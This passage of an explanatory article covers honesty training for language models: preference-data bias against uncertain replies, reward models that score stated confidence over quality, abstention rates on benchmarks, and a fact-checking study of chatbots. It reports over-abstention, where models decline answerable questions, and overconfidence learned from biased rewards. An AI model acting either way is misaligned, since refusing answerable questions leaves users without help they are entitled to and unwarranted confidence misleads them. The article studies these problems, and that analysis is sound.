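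People may still prefer confident replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the preference data used to train models, in which people choose the better of two replies, and found a bias against replies that express uncertainty. Training on these choices would teach a model not to express uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, whether or not the replies were good.

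These biases could undo some of the benefit of honesty fine-tuning if a developer trains a model to abstain and then trains it on ordinary preference data. This isn't certain, because preference data varies. OLMo 3, for example, declined far more biography requests after preference training than before.

### Would users leave?

The commercial objection to honesty training is that people won't use a model that keeps saying "I don't know". Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested in *The Conversation* in 2025 that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon it. This was a prediction, and he had no data on users leaving.

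Abstention rates on benchmarks make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy, and SimpleQA also consists of questions chosen for their difficulty. A model that declines half of such questions may decline very few of the ones people ordinarily ask. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its high abstention rate on SimpleQA, so it evidently didn't expect that rate to drive users away. Google's two cautious models are weaker evidence of what the public will accept, since only selected users had access to them when Artificial Analysis published its results.

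The objection and the user studies can both be right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedges that improved people's answers also reduced their confidence in the system. A company that measures success by satisfaction or repeat visits could therefore reject a change that helps its users. Competition makes this more likely, because rival models will answer the questions a cautious model declines, and users often can't tell when those answers are wrong.

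However, the studies don't show that over-abstention is harmless. The benefit that Kim and colleagues found supports expressing doubt, but it may not carry over to models that withhold the answer entirely. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but..." still gets an answer to weigh or check, which a bare "I don't know" doesn't provide.

Many errors in current products could be fixed without abstaining. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, British fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of those questions. Many replies were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Adding a date or the words "in England" would often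 have fixed these errors, whereas declining to answer would also have removed everything useful in the replies.
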